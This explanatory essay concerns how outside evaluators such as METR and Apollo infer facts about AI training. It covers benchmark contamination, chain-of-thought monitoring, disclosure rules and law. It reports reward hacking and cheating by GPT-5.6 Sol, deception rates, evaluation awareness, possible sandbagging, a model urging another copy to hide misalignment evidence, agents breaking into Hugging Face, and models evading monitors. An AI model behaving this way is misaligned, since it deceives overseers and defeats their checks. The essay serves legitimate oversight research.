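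Apollo's work is the most relevant. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to records of changes made during training and to versions of models saved during it. Two of the four claims they will test are that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that the reasoning behind any such subversion would be detectable. To test both, they would naturally find out what the graders saw.

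Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The publication rules also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based only on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

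## Using an inference about training in an evaluation

Evaluators mostly want to know what a model can do and how it will behave, and they can often find out by testing it. A company choosing a coding assistant can try several on its own repository without knowing which rewards produced them. Evaluators need facts about training when their conclusion has to cover situations they can't test, or when training may have affected the test itself.

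| Use | When measuring behaviour is enough | When the evaluator needs a fact about training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a benchmark score | The evaluator has new, private tasks like the ones that matter | The score comes from public problems but has to stand for a wider skill |
| Predicting behaviour in deployment | The test uses a fair sample of real use | The model recognises tests, or the developer trained it on similar ones |
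| Relying on the chain of thought | The model can't do the task without writing out the steps | The evaluator wants to conclude something from a thought's absence |

### Reading a benchmark score

A model may do well on a public benchmark because it has the skill or because it trained on the problems, and the available tests for prior training on the problems are often too weak to show which. Using new tasks avoids this ambiguity. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether a model can reproduce the details of a task before solving it.

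A score can still be useful when a model has trained on similar problems. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR expected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, to be quite similar to ones OpenAI had directly trained on. That training is useful practice if the model will be used to solve such problems, but it matters more if the score is treated as a measure of general engineering ability. METR based its main estimate on its own tasks and used the SWE-bench Verified score only as support.

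Evaluators should also be careful about attributing score differences to training. According to OpenAI's playbook, the UK's AI Security Institute raised performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59% by increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Two evaluators with different budgets could therefore get very different scores from the same model.

### Predicting behaviour in deployment

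OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one set of rewards in unusual detail. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks lacked the necessary network access, some search tools returned only error codes, and some questions referred to an image that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI then measured how often the model deceived users in similar situations.

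| Where OpenAI measured deception | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Representative conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% | 56% |

The first three tests resemble the training environments, so they may overstate how much more honest GPT-5 is elsewhere. Someone with only those results would want to know about the training. Knowing about it matters less given the last row, which comes from conversations representative of ordinary use and shows a smaller but still large improvement. However, a monitor made that measurement by reading the chain of thought, so it depends on the reasoning being informative.

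Evaluators have to stage rare, high-stakes situations because representative conversations don't help with them, and the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 tests in which high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the model's abilities or block its release. OpenAI's playbook reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test, compared with none when the incentive was absent. The model may have answered correctly because it had no inclination to underperform, or because it knew that the test was about honesty. Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

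A capability test gives stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. If the model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task, however it learned to. A failure shows inability only if the model was performing as well as it could, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities has to know whether training suppressed them.

### Relying on the chain of thought

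An evaluator can test whether a model needs written reasoning by comparing its performance with and without that reasoning. In experiments in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), models had to use clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice that the model had used it. For tasks this demanding, evidence about behaviour can justify considerable trust in monitoring.

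It is harder to infer that a model has no bad intentions from reasoning that doesn't mention any. METR ran a monitor on 51 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's transcripts to look for deliberate underperformance. It flagged seven, all false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If the same detection rate applied here and the transcripts were independent, the model could consider underperforming in up to about 7% of runs, since at that rate the monitor would have about a 5% chance of catching no real cases in 51 transcripts. If graders had penalised such thoughts during training, the detection rate could be far below 79%. Reading more transcripts wouldn't reveal this, so the evaluator would have to ask the developer.

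### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test or use a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

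METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) At $t=h$ the chance is exactly one half.

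Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in six. Judged on these attempts alone, its time horizon depends on how the evaluator treats the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 25% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 75% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator discards those attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

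For Sol, the same choice gave METR three very different estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done about as well as on its other attempts at tasks of that length |
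| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting credit by any method shows the ability |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This probably underestimates Sol's ability, because Sol may sometimes have cheated on tasks it could have solved. Discarding the cheating attempts would overestimate its ability if Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took 8 hours or more when METR (2026) introduced this version.

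The problem was much smaller for earlier models than for Sol, whose highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest. METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs, and marking them as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. OpenAI's playbook reports that a similar correction for GPT-5.4 lowered the estimate from about 13 hours to 6.

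METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

### What the cheating suggests about training

Some of OpenAI's graders may have rewarded similar exploits, but METR believes that its own prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Sol might also have learned to examine its surroundings thoroughly from properly graded tasks or by imitating an earlier model.

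The cheating doesn't show that OpenAI trained Sol on METR's tasks. If Sol had memorised the solutions, it would have had less need to look for them. Like special-casing, the cheating doesn't show that OpenAI meant to reward this behaviour.

Even if OpenAI published every grader and listed every exploit it had rewarded, METR still wouldn't have a reliable time horizon, because it wouldn't know whether Sol could have solved the affected tasks without cheating. To get a reliable estimate, METR would have to close the loopholes, rerun the tasks, and add more long ones. Information about the training would instead help METR judge whether the cheating is likely to continue in ordinary use.

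METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents during its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as seeking power. But a company that catches obvious misbehaviour may still miss subtle misbehaviour. METR partly recognised this and warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

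GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months later, fits that description closely. It cheated much less than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. Either better values or better concealment could produce this combination. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

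### The assurance checklist and the risk questionnaire

METR began to ask for such facts in a systematic way when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model and the company. The GPT-5 system card pairs three of METR's assumptions with summaries of what OpenAI told it:

- **Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation.** OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
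- **The model was not unexpectedly good at sabotage or underperforming on purpose.** OpenAI said the measured abilities were in line with the increase in effective training compute. It also knew of no particular reason to think the reasoning was less monitorable than METR would assume.
- **OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results.** OpenAI said it knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

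METR says the answers raised its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

The checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also covered how OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI said, for example, that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR sent the questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. METR states that it assumed the answers were true and did not verify them. In METR's published summary, the assurance about monitorable reasoning names GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which looks like a leftover from the earlier evaluation. OpenAI's answer may have named the right model, but readers can't check.

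In early 2026, METR extended the approach from single models to whole companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and collected non-public information about them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the information included architectural details and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also ran four benchmarks without written reasoning. For Sol, OpenAI provided updated answers to the main claims in the questionnaire METR had developed for that project.

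OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, as it had for earlier models. For some of those models, METR had only a limited sample. METR read 81 transcripts of raw chain of thought for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, some from an early version of the model.

### What an unverified answer is worth

An honest answer is only as good as the developer's own knowledge. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that graders penalised misaligned reasoning, and asks the developer. If this did not happen, the developer will say so. If it did, suppose the developer still denies it half the time because it hasn't noticed. A denial then lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%:

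$$\frac{0.10\times0.5}{0.10\times0.5+0.90\times1}\approx 0.05$$

If the developer has scanned its training runs with a tool that would catch 95% of such errors and found none, the probability falls to about 0.6%. So the evaluator should ask how the developer knows that no such error occurred. Before OpenAI scanned its past runs, an employee who denied that any grader had seen GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning would have been wrong but would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

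A developer's claim of "no direct training pressure" doesn't rule out indirect effects from rewarding final answers, and "did not intentionally train" doesn't rule out accidents. An evaluator can at least ask about each possibility separately.

A developer may also have little reason to check its training runs for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies examine training mainly to fix problems with capability and usability, and may not search for scheming that doesn't show in the finished product. The post adds that even a competent internal investigation wouldn't give outsiders evidence they have reason to trust.

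METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a plan to analyse a developer's internal incidents and assess whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR also called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

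### Who decides what the public can read

METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

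The review can remove information that readers need to judge an assurance. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions to the GPT-5 report included details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, as well as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Readers therefore know roughly what OpenAI said about training but can't tell how carefully it was worded.

Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily lead to more public disclosure. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, including training information, is commercially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow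 redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, and model architecture remains off limits.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begun under an earlier arrangement, was published that November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help others speed up AI development too.

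A review may have no redactions because it contained less to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. They based the review solely on Anthropic's own report.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to record what an evaluator would want to know. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the computing power, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For a model trained with RL, that last item should cover the rewards at least in outline, although the annex doesn't mention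 rewards or graders.

Outside evaluators don't receive this documentation. Companies provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. The Act's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report describes the model's training method and data, and how these differ from those of the company's other models.

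The Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training. The official template covers public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, including data produced by distillation. An accurate summary could therefore help with a dispute like the one over Kimi K3. It would be less useful for working out which reward was used, because the same maths problems could be used for SFT, outcome rewards or process rewards.

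California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to describe how they trained the model. They can redact trade secrets but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the unredacted version for five years. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level public summary of training datasets.

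SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives a developer a reason not to lie about training that bears on such a risk, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also focuses more on safety frameworks and incidents than on training methods.

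| Requirement | What it covers about training | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Methods, design choices, data, compute and what the model is meant to optimise | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Training method and data, and differences from the company's other models | AI Office |
| EU summary of training content | Main types and sources of data | The public |
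| California's SB 53 | No training method; risk assessments may mention it | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's law | The public, from 2027 |

Voluntary disclosure has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the index changed its indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The overall score covers much more than training, so a company could raise it considerably without disclosing any of the rewards used to train its models.

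### An entry for an evaluation report

An evaluator who must rely on an inference about training should record it in a form others can check. Here are two ways to write up the same inference about Sol, as of June 2026. The 65% figure is an illustrative judgement.

| Part of the entry | Badly written | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI trained Sol to cheat. | Some of Sol's RL environments probably gave full reward to attempts that exploited the grader. |
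| Evidence | Sol cheats constantly and has a time horizon of 270 hours. | METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol probed hidden tests in one task and extracted the expected answer in another. |
| Rival explanations | None. | METR's instructions encouraged the behaviour; Sol imitated an earlier model; Sol learned to search thoroughly on properly graded tasks. |
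| Confidence | Very high, because there are several examples. | About 65%. METR reports no experiment that separates these explanations, and OpenAI saw little successful reward hacking in the part of o3's training it studied. |
| Decision that depends on it | Nobody should use Sol. | Whether to reduce human review of code if the next model cheats less. Sol's own code needs review whatever the cause. |
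| Question for the developer | Do you train your models responsibly? | How many highly rewarded coding rollouts did you check for exploits, and what share contained one? Did you then repair the graders, penalise the cheating you detected, or both? |

The last question matters because the two remedies have different risks. If OpenAI repaired the graders, exploits would stop earning rewards whether or not anyone noticed them. If it only penalised the cheating it detected, the next model could learn to cheat in ways the detector misses.

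OpenAI later said that its training penalises cheating, but this answers only part of the question. A cautious evaluator would therefore keep the human review and test Astra on loopholes unlike those OpenAI is known to check.
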